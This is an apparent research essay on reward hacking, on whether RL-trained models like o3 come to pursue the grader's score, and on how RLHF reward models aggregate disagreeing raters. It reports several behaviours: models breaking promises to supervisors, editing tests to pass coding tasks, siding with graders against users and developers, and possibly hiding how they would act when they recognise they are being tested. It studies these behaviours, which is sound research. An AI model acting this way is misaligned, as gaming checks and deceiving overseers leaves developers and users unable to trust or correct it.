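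A budget test also needs a definition of failure. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as occurring only when a policy becomes worse than the starting one, which in the example happens above a KL divergence of 16. But the gold reward starts to fall at 4. Between those points, the policy is still better than it was at the start, but further optimisation favours worse answers. Under the second view, outer failure depends on whether training rewarded bad behaviour, so this decline could already count.

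## Whether trained models come to pursue the reward score

Limiting optimisation during training offers less protection if the trained policy keeps optimising on its own. A chatbot that has learned to pad its answers gets no worse once training stops, but one that pursues a high score may keep looking for new ways to get one. Reward-seeking means choosing actions because they should score well with the grader, which can be a reward model or, for code, a program that runs tests.

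### What each side expects

Hubinger's test doesn't predict that training will produce a model that truly optimises its objective. The argument for expecting such a model is that a policy can score well on almost any task by working out what its grader rewards, so training should make this reasoning more common. If so, reward-seeking should increase as reinforcement learning continues, and a model should change its behaviour when it learns that its grader rewards different things.

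Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever the network was computing at the time. His account suggests that a coding model would instead acquire habits and aims related to code, and that learning what the grader prefers shouldn't change them much. After revising his account in 2025, Turner predicted only that reward-seeking won't arise spontaneously in ordinary training.

Observing a model in training can't show whether it pursues the reward score, because a policy that does so acts the same as one that pursues what the developers want whenever the grader rewards what they want. The model's written reasoning provides limited evidence. In one test, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but stray metadata showed that the grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. However, researchers picked that transcript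 by hand, and information about a grader can affect a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. Researchers can also describe in the prompt what the grader rewards, but the model may recognise that it is being tested. GPT-5.5 did so in one case where the grader's criteria conflicted with the user's preferences, and it wrote its code in the style the user preferred.

### Teaching one model two opposite stories

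Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided this problem by using further training to change what models believed. A language model wrote thousands of articles, memos and style guides set in a fictional world. In one version of that world, OpenAI's code grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python), while users prefer ordinary loops. The researchers trained one copy of a model on documents from this version and another on documents with the two preferences swapped. Each training set had about 9,200 documents, none of which described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

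The method needs two parties with opposite tastes. In a preliminary version, the documents covered only one party at a time, and the results were useless. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and started using them. Similarly, a model whose only goal is to serve users might treat the grader's taste as a clue to the users' taste.

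Let $R(G_f,D_{\neg f})$ be how often a model's code shows feature $f$ when the grader $G$ prefers it and the other party $D$ prefers the opposite. The grader gap is

$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

It is 100 percentage points if the model always follows the grader, and −100 if it always follows the other party.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurement always identified the party each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to slightly favour the grader. The researchers attribute this to training too weak to overcome the unmodified model's existing preference for the grader. That is plausible, but it makes the size of any single gap less reliable than a change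 in the gap between two versions of a model.

### What happened over o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved stages, from one reinforcement learning run of o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three matters of coding style and every pairing of grader, users, leadership and EU law. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

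On average, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other three parties. The gaps between those other parties changed much less, which is evidence that the later models hadn't simply become better at absorbing documents. But the increase was clear on only two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

The researchers also ran a version about honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool it needed to finish the job. In the documents, OpenAI's leadership always wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, in roughly 300 runs per condition.

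| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Switching what the grader rewarded from honesty to task completion roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the grader rewarded task completion and 9% of the time when it rewarded honesty. The 87% is close to its rate before reading any documents, so most of the change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. The 9% isn't reassuring either, because in that condition the model was being honest against its developers' stated wishes. A second task, which tempted models to falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

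Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, where both learned to pass by editing the tests. When the choice was between comprehensions and loops, the average grader gap was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheated. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, points out that cheating alone doesn't imply reward-seeking, because a model might skip hard tests out of habit. But the documents never mentioned editing tests, so a habit of editing them wouldn't explain why gpt-oss-120b followed the grader's preference about loops.

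These results count against the view that information about the grader makes little difference. They bear less directly on Turner's narrower prediction, because the researchers supplied the beliefs about what the grader rewarded, and a normal developer would add safety training. Still, the documents were the same for every checkpoint, so they can't easily explain why the late checkpoint responded so much more.

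The evidence for a trend comes from a single run. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but did not find the effect. Olmo may not be a reward-seeker, but Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret, because they had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked. Both studies also used an automatic grader for code. Training against a reward model fitted to human choices might have a different effect, and a chatbot trained that way might reason about its grader mainly in conversation.

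### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Teun van der Weij wrote the paper with colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and they tested the framework on several models and training set-ups. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

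A made-up calculation shows how this could happen. Spread $n$ training steps evenly over $K$ environments. In each environment there is a local habit that works well, and every step there adds $h$ to the logarithm of its strength. Steps elsewhere add nothing. Reasoning about the grader helps less, so it gains only $s$ per step, but it gains from every step in every environment. The odds of reward-seeking against the local habit then follow

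$$\log(\text{odds after})=\log(\text{odds before})+n\left(s-\frac{h}{K}\right).$$

Suppose the odds of reward-seeking against local habits start at 1 to 1,000, with $n=600$, $s=0.02$ and $h=0.1$. With two environments, local habits end up far ahead. With 100 environments and the same amount of training, reward-seeking ends up ahead by about 89 to 1.

The toy model in *Physics of RL* is different but gives a similar result. With enough extra variety, reward-seeking reasoning dominated by the end of training, however rare it was at the start. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability required multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

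These models assume that a way of reasoning learned in one environment carries over to the rest, but wanting to do what users ask carries over too. If the grader always rewards what users want, training in varied environments gives reward-seeking no advantage over honest helpfulness. Reward-seeking gains an advantage when the grader rewards something else, because only the reward-seeker collects those points. Each faulty reward may therefore reinforce a bad answer and also favour policies that attend to the grader.

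The hypothesis also complicates the usual remedy for inner failures, which is to vary the training. That worked for CoinRun because the agent lost reward when it ignored the coin. But as Højmark and colleagues note, a reward-seeker that predicts the grader correctly in each new situation scores as well as a model with good intentions, so training has nothing to correct.

### A model trained to please reward models

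In the 2025 study *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model to seek reward. It aimed to do whatever it believed the reward models used in RLHF would rate highly, even when it knew that users wouldn't want it. The researchers first trained it on synthetic documents describing this kind of model and the errors that reward models make, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. Hubinger writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that the remaining traits came "for free".

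The finished model exploited five errors that the team had left out of that second stage, as well as new errors that it learned about only during testing. Separate habits can't easily explain this, since the model couldn't have formed a habit around an error it had never encountered. The study therefore shows that a language model can have a general disposition to please reward models and can apply it to unfamiliar cases. Four teams who didn't know the model's objective then tried to discover it, which let the researchers compare auditing methods. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released a public replication so that others could do the same.

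We can't conclude from the model that ordinary RLHF produces such a disposition, or tell how often it does, because the model's makers told it what reward models get wrong. Hubinger observes that a policy normally has no information about its reward and searches blindly until something works. A disposition that researchers install with a modest amount of training may also be shallower than one that develops over a long run, a doubt that Højmark and colleagues raise about their own test models.

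### One model, two verdicts

If the base objective is the reward model's score, a policy that competently pursues that score for its own sake is inner aligned by the 2019 definition. Any harm it does on purpose must then come from the difference between the score and what the designers wanted, so the failure is one of outer alignment.

If every reward the policy received in training was also correct, those rewards were consistent with both doing what the designers wanted and getting a high score. The policy learned to pursue the score, so on the second view this is goal misgeneralization, a form of inner misalignment.

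| What the policy pursues | Rewards given in training | 2019 definition | Second view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score, for its own sake | All correct | Outer | Inner |
| The score, for its own sake | Some rewarded bad behaviour | Outer | Outer |
| Another goal, with high scores as a way to avoid being changed | All correct | Inner | Inner |

The verdicts in the top row conflict, but people can reach either one while agreeing on the facts. If a policy that pursues only a high score misbehaves under a working reward model, the reward model must be wrong on some inputs that training never reached. The 2019 definition counts that error as outer misalignment, and the second view doesn't.

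The contrastive-beliefs experiment can't distinguish the top row from the bottom row, because its definition of reward-seeking covers both models that pursue the score for its own sake and models that pursue it to protect something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says that other motives close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible. A policy with one of these motives would be slightly misaligned by the 2019 definition, even if nobody could tell from its behaviour in training.

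Hubinger now describes inner alignment as making sure that models behave well "for the right reasons", so that they also behave well where nobody can check. By that standard, a model that is honest only because its grader rewards honesty would not be inner aligned, even if it pursued the base objective exactly. This would also reverse the 2019 verdict. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses terms even more loosely, listing goal misgeneralization among those that are synonymous with reward hacking or close to it.

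Reward-seeking also weakens the best argument for the second view. Two reward functions that agree on everything in training produce the same policy, but if that policy seeks a high score, it will act differently once it learns which of the two its grader uses. The o3 checkpoints had finished their reinforcement learning before they were given information about the grader's invented preferences, and the late checkpoint still acted on them. A score that was never given in training can therefore cause harm through the policy's information about its grader. Turner's claim that a flaw is harmless until training reinforces it also fails for such a policy. The rewards a policy received are the right place to look for the cause if the policy is made up of habits, but for a reward-seeker the rest of the reward model matters as well.

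### Telling a wish from a habit

A chatbot that pads its answers might be pursuing a high score or might just have learned to write at length. Developers could train one copy on documents saying that the reward model scores short answers higher and users prefer long ones, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. If padding is a habit, both copies should keep padding. If the chatbot is pursuing the score, the first copy should start writing short answers, even though its documents say users prefer long ones. Running the same test on an earlier checkpoint would show whether reinforcement learning had created the difference. The evidence would be stronger if the chatbot read about a flaw it had never encountered and then began to exploit it, as Anthropic's constructed model did.

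If nothing changes, the developers need to check that the copies remembered the documents during the task. Højmark and colleagues found that models which could recite a planted fact when asked often failed to use it in their work. They also expect that more capable models may recognise a planted belief and hide how they would otherwise act on it.

Researchers can also test whether a model pursues reward by examining its internal representations. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. A habit that didn't depend on that representation should not have changed. Detecting such a representation is much weaker evidence on its own. A monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, but a model can represent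 its grader without that affecting its behaviour.

It would take a different test to distinguish a policy that pursues the score for its own sake from one that pursues it to protect another goal. In that test, the model would believe that the grader still gives scores but can no longer affect the model or anything it pursues besides the score. A policy that pursues the score for its own sake should keep doing so, while one that was protecting another goal would have no reason to.

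## What a single reward model computes when raters disagree

So far we have treated raters' approval as a single number, $h(y)$, as if they all agreed on each answer's value. In practice they often disagree, but the reward model still has to give each answer one score. Under idealised conditions, these scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule.

### How much raters disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how often raters disagree. They obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets whose makers had published only combined judgements. They counted a pair of answers as disputed if raters preferred different answers, leaving out pairs on which every rater was indifferent or had only a slight preference.

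| Dataset | Pairs | Raters per pair | Disputed pairs | Strong preferences on both sides | Agreement (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 10,000 | 4 | 39% | 11% | 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2 | 12,000 | 3 to 5 | 24% | 15% | 0.39 |

The published version of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with the most disagreement among raters, so developers who trained on it saw less of it than there was.

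The researchers then read samples of disputed pairs to find out why the raters disagreed. Length contributed to 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in an answer contributed to only 14% and 24%. Most disputes therefore came from differences in taste or from vague prompts, and more careful raters would still have disagreed. Some disputes were about safety. In one, a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one answer rejected the idea while the other listed some methods.

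People are also inconsistent with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines two datasets in which people scored answers, and finds that the typical rater's preference scores routinely differed by 15 points or more on similar prompts. Removing a few unreliable people would therefore not get rid of these inconsistencies.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. It can be the rater's identity, income or mood, or the instructions the rater was following, and often nobody records it. A rater's interpretation of the criteria can also be hidden context, as it was when Anthropic researchers collected judgements of what is helpful and harmless. In a 2022 paper quoted in *Three Models of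 RLHF Annotation* (2026), they say they mostly "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit".

Let $z$ stand for the hidden context and $v_z(a)$ for the value that answer $a$ has to a rater in that context. If raters always choose the answer they value more, the pooled data show $a$ beating $b$ with probability

$$P(a\succ b)=\Pr_z\big[v_z(a)>v_z(b)\big],$$

where a tie counts as half a win. The reward model learns only from these pooled probabilities. If $a$ wins 60% of the time, perhaps 60% of raters firmly prefer it, or perhaps all raters find the two answers close and pick $a$ slightly more often. The two cases look the same in the data.

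### The Borda theorem

Siththaranjan and colleagues make three assumptions. Raters have made unlimited comparisons, every pair of answers came up equally often, and the reward model is flexible enough to give each answer any score. With $m$ possible answers, the Borda count of $a$ is its average chance of winning,

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac1m\sum_{b}P(a\succ b).$$

In an election with three candidates, the same rule gives two points for each first place on a ballot and one for each second place, because those are the numbers of rivals that the voter ranks lower. The theorem says that a reward model $r$ fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss satisfies

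$$r(a)>r(b)\iff \mathrm{BC}(a)>\mathrm{BC}(b).$$

The proof is short. At the best fit, a small change to any one score can't reduce the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to each $r(a)$ is zero. Working out that derivative gives

$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big)=\sum_{c\neq a}P(a\succ c).$$

The left side is the number of rivals the reward model predicts $a$ will beat, and the right side is the number it actually beats on average. Fitting therefore makes each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Adding $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$ to both sides includes the comparison of $a$ with itself, and the left side becomes $F(r(a))$, where $F(t)=\sum_c\sigma(t-r(c))$ is the same function for every answer. Since $F$ is strictly increasing, an answer with more wins must have a higher score.

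If an answer wins every comparison, its best-fitting score is infinite. Developers can avoid this by adding a small penalty on large scores, and the theorem still holds.

The equation is much older than RLHF. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who worked on the formula before Bradley and Terry did. Zermelo assumed that the choices followed the formula, but the proof above doesn't need this assumption and holds however much the raters disagree.

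### When the majority's favourite loses

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the theorem with five people who rank three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. The table counts each colour's wins and gives the scores a Bradley-Terry fit would assign, with green's score set to zero.

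| | Wins against red | Wins against green | Wins against blue | Total | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 | 1.55 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 | 1.24 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Three of the five raters prefer blue to red, but the reward model ranks red first. It predicts that red would beat blue in 58% of comparisons, when the true figure is 40%. This happens because the model has only one number per colour to fit all the comparisons, and red's unanimous win over green raises red's number. Training then widens the gap between red and blue. If the starting policy gives the three colours equally often and the KL penalty is $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy answers "red" about 95% of the time.

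Red is still a defensible winner, since nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda count favours broadly acceptable options over ones that a narrower majority strongly supports. Critics complain that it rewards bland options.

The influence of green, which nobody ranks first, is harder to defend. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two and scores 0.41 higher. With green added, blue scores 0.31 lower than red, though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. The result also depends on how often green appears. When answers appear in comparisons at different rates, the Borda count becomes an average weighted by how often each rival appears. If red and blue appear equally often, red scores higher only when green makes up more than a fifth of the answers.

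In RLHF, language models usually write the answers that raters compare, so the models' writing habits help determine the weights. A model may express one idea in dozens of slightly different ways and another in only one. Halpern and colleagues warn that these near-copies can change the scores of other answers even if no rater changes their opinion.

Some developers first replace the raters' individual choices on each pair with the majority's choice. The reward model then follows a different voting rule, which would put blue first here.

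### Strong preferences count for little

Borda count also ignores how much people care. Suppose that 80% of raters value answer A one unit more than answer B, while 20% value B ten units more than A, and that each rater chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Raters in the majority pick A 73.1% of the time, and raters in the minority almost never do. A therefore wins

$$0.8\times0.731+0.2\times0.00005\approx58.5\%$$

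of comparisons, and the reward model scores it $\log(0.585/0.415)\approx0.34$ higher than B. But the average value of A minus that of B is $0.8\times1-0.2\times10=-1.2$, so B is better on average by 1.2 units.

Even if the minority cared a hundred times as much, the fitted gap would change by less than 0.0001. Those raters already choose B nearly every time, so they have no way to show a stronger preference.

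Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a realistic case in which a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college and asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Most customers come from high-income families and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which is a small convenience for most users but a serious loss for students who need the grant to afford college.

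They also show that Borda count is an average of percentiles. In each hidden context, it replaces an answer's value with the share of all answers that it beats, then averages these shares. They tested this with a simulation in which the options are numbers from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 is worth its own number to everyone, while each option $a$ above 0.8 is worth $2a$ to half the raters and nothing to the other half. The option at 0.9 is worth 0.9 on average, but its Borda count is 0.5, the same as an option worth 0.4 to everyone. The reward model's learned scores closely followed the Borda counts and departed from the average values.

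Ignoring the strength of preferences can be an advantage because, as the researchers point out, deferring to whichever group has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Comparisons may not contain enough information to find the answer with the highest average value. Suppose half the raters value B three units more than A, the other half value it one unit less, and everyone always picks the answer they value more. A and B each win half the time, and B is better on average by one unit. If the first group instead values B one unit more and the second values it three units less, the choices are exactly the same, but A is now better by one unit. No method that uses only these choices can distinguish the two cases. Asking raters for numerical values would avoid this problem, provided raters answer honestly and the numbers mean the same thing to different people.

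Hidden context is sometimes harmless. If it adds the same kind of random noise to the value of every answer, the reward model still ranks answers by their average value. Ordinary carelessness can add noise of this kind, but the Pell Grant case is different because a student's income affects the value of some answers much more than others.

### Why raters gain by misreporting

Raters who understand Borda count can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying, even about a comparison that doesn't involve their favourite. In the colour example, red wins when the three supporters of blue honestly rank it second. If one of them claims to prefer green to red, red wins one fewer comparison and ties with blue at six. If two do, blue wins outright.

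Raters can also exaggerate their preferences. In the example with A and B, the majority mildly preferred A and picked it only 73% of the time. If they picked it every time, A's lead would rise from 0.34 to 1.39, to the detriment of the minority, who care much more.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for whether a method of combining preferences is immune to such lies. To pass, a method must give each participant their favourite of the outcomes they could bring about with everyone else's reports held fixed. Borda count fails because, with the other four reports fixed, a supporter of blue can bring about either a win for red or a tie, and reporting honestly leads to the win for red even though they prefer the tie.

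*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) argues that strategic voting matters less for reward models than for elections, because the possible answers are so numerous and the result is a scoring rule instead of a single winner. Each rater also sees only a few pairs. A rater who wants to help blue by voting against red has to know that red is blue's main rival, and may never see a pair that includes red. A rater can exaggerate without knowing this, by treating every mild preference as a firm one.

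### Two objectives in one reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on language models using HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons. Raters judged half of the pairs by which answer was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. When a reward model is trained on all the pairs, its input doesn't include which standard the rater used.

At first this caused little trouble, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were meant to provoke bad behaviour, and the reward models could infer the standard from the prompt. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 judge a random half of the dataset again by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the original rater, the two agreed 63% of the time.

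They then tested the reward models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one.

They also trained reward models with a method of their own, distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $s$ for each answer, and training fits the formula

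$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If an answer does well by one standard and badly by the other, its comparisons have inconsistent results, and the reward model can account for them by increasing $s$. The other version spreads probability over ten score levels. In both, developers can rank answers cautiously, using a score so low that the model gives the answer only a 1% chance of being worse.

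| Reward model | Trained on | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, ranked cautiously | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten levels, ranked cautiously | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

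The standard model trained on both kinds of label preferred the harmful answer in 47 of 187 pairs. Harmful answers do what the user asked, so raters can prefer them for helpfulness, which partly offsets their losses on harmlessness. Both versions that learned a range of scores did worse than the standard model until the researchers ranked answers cautiously. With cautious ranking, the version with ten score levels preferred the harmful answer in 25 pairs, but its accuracy on helpfulness was two percentage points lower than the standard model's.

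The range of scores can also reveal unrecorded context. For the version with a mean and a spread, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in value came from differences between answers rather than from unrecorded context. Differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the mixture.

The experiment probably overstates how much hidden context contributes to jailbreaks in practice, because the relabelling removed a clue that reward models could otherwise use. The researchers also compared only the scores of existing answers and didn't train chatbots on them.

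Zhang and colleagues trained a standard reward model to predict helpfulness ratings on a five-point scale, using ratings combined across human raters. On average, it scored the two answers in a pair 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on the better one, 1.22 points apart when they disagreed, and 0.86 points apart when most called it a tie. The model therefore separated the answers in disputed pairs nearly as widely as those in agreed pairs. A reward model that predicted a range of scores was better at distinguishing disputed pairs from agreed ones.

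### When unanimous preferences lose

The Borda theorem allows the reward model to score each answer independently. Real reward models compute scores from features of the text, so changing the score of one answer also changes others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They checked it against two standard requirements, or axioms, for voting rules:

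- **Pareto optimality:** if every rater prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher score.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores follow that ranking.

A fully flexible reward model meets the first requirement. If everyone prefers red to green, anyone who ranks green above some third colour also ranks red above it, so red wins more comparisons. The model fails the second requirement in the colour example because the majority ranking there is blue, red, green. Ge and colleagues prove that a weighted sum fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss can violate both requirements, as can one fitted with any of a broad class of similar loss functions. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note a wrong value in the proof but say the result still holds once it is corrected.

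In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) use a single rater to show how unanimity can fail. The table adds numbers to their example, with the rater giving the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1. The reward model must choose two weights whose squares sum to one, which limits how large its scores can be.

| Answer | Features | Value to the rater | Fitted score |
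|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The rater prefers C to B, but the reward model ranks B higher. A differs from the other two mainly in the first feature, so the reward model can confidently predict both comparisons involving A by putting almost all the weight on that feature. B and C have nearly identical features, so ranking them in the wrong order adds little to the training loss.

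A real reward model has no such fixed limit on its weights, but disagreement between raters has a similar effect. When raters are divided over a pair of answers, scoring the two far apart produces a large loss on every comparison where the rater chose the lower-scored answer. This keeps the weights small, and the model can underweight small differences on which all raters agree.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with more complex reward models, whether the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or the output of a small neural network with limits on its parameters. Under suitable assumptions, unanimity holds for weighted sums of features if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the two answers in every pair are the same distance apart, but majority consistency can still fail under those conditions.

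These theorems show that violations can occur, but not how common they are in the large networks that developers use. Nasipuri and colleagues provide some evidence from real data that records each person's choices. On one such dataset, their method for penalising violations produced 16% fewer violations than an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, though both methods used weighted sums.

When there are many raters, they rarely all agree, so the first requirement seldom applies. Hollender and Kraiczy think it matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles. A reward model trained on judgements of helpfulness and toxicity could then score one answer above another that is both more helpful and less toxic.

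### Whose preferences prevail

If raters disagree, the result also depends on who they are. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research by Ali and colleagues in which both the raters' demographics and how developers handled disagreement changed the trained model's behavior.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on questions from US opinion surveys. Elle had each model score every possible answer to a question, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models were closest on average to people from the American South with less formal education, and further from some religious groups and from people with more extreme political views. They also tended to rank the groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67. Prompting the models to favour a particular group's views did not remove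 the bias.

Most of the seven models date from 2023, and they are not the ones behind leading chatbots. The method also makes a reward model with small score gaps look like an evenly divided population, so a close match between a model and a group may partly reflect how divided the group is.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested finished language models, including commercial ones. They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers to everyday requests. Different answers emphasised traditional values, secular values, security or self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, almost all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of the human preference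 scores. Reward models may not be the main cause, because a language model's values also depend on the text it learned from and its other training.

This uniformity also affects the next round of comparisons, because raters can choose only from the answers they see. In 60% to 80% of cases, four answers from the same model included none that reflected traditional values, or none that emphasised security. A rater who would have preferred such an answer has no way to say so, and collecting more comparisons of this kind doesn't help. Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one that emphasised security from 30% to 53%.

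## Whether a failure of aggregation is an outer alignment failure

When raters disagree, a reward model ranks answers by Borda count, even if its developers never meant to choose a voting rule. If this leaves many users worse off than another rule would have, one could call the result outer misalignment, deny that it is misalignment at all, or decline to judge until someone says how to settle the raters' disagreement.

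An example adapted from Halpern and colleagues helps compare these views. Answer A is worth 2 to everyone. Answer B is worth 3 to 60% of raters and 1 to the other 40%. Raters always pick the answer worth more to them, so B wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher score.

| Standard | A | B | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value | 2 | 2.2 | B |
| Share of raters who prefer it | 40% | 60% | B |
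| Nash welfare | 2 | 1.93 | A |
| Value to the worst-off rater | 2 | 1 | A |

Nash welfare multiplies people's values together instead of adding them, which favours evenly spread benefits. The table gives the geometric mean, which ranks answers the same way. The same comparisons and reward model meet two of these standards and fail the other two.

### If the goal is average welfare

By the 2019 definition, an objective is outer aligned if it matches the intended goal. Designers who want the highest average value are not training for it, because a comparison shows which answer a rater prefers but not by how much. In the case above, training favours the answer with the higher average only by luck. If B were worth nothing to the minority, its average would fall to 1.8, below A's, but every rater would make the same choices and training would still favour B.

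The case for calling this an outer failure is strong because the only fault is in the objective. The raters know what they want, the comparisons are unlimited, the reward model fits those comparisons, and the policy does what its rewards encourage.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much welfare this can cost. Let $W(\pi)$ be the average value that users get from policy $\pi$. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio

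$$\sup_{\text{populations}}\;\frac{\max_{\pi}W(\pi)}{W(\pi_{\text{method}})}.$$

A distortion of 1 is perfect. A distortion of 3 means that some population gets only a third of the average value it could have had.

They assume that each user's values lie between 0 and 1, and that a user prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(x)-u(y)))$, where $u$ is that user's value for an answer. The number $\eta$ measures how reliably choices follow values. With $\eta=5$, a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99.3% of the time. The bounds depend on the quantity

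$$D=\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is about 2.5 when $\eta=5$ and about 5 when $\eta=10$. They compare standard preference training with Nash learning from human feedback, which gives answers no scores and instead trains a policy to hold its own in comparisons with any rival policy.

| Method | Distortion with no KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least $D$ | At least $D$ |
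| Nash learning | $D$ | $D$ |
| Standard preference training | More than $D$, at most $D^2$; at least about $\eta$ when $\eta$ is large | Can grow exponentially with $\eta$, or without any bound |

The first row holds when there are many possible answers. An example with $\eta=5$ shows why no method can do better. Suppose 2.5% of users value one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 97.5% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. When the special answer is compared with another, the minority nearly always picks it, and the majority picks the other answer only slightly more often than chance. These effects cancel, so every answer wins half its comparisons and the data don't show which one is special, even though its average value is about 0.025 and that of each other answer is about 0.01.

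The proof for Nash learning is short. For values between 0 and 1, the curve $\sigma$ lies below a simple linear expression:

$$\sigma\big(\eta(u(x)-u(y))\big)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\eta\big(L\,u(x)-\ell\,u(y)\big),\qquad L=\tfrac14,\quad \ell=\frac{\sigma(\eta)-\frac12}{\eta}.$$

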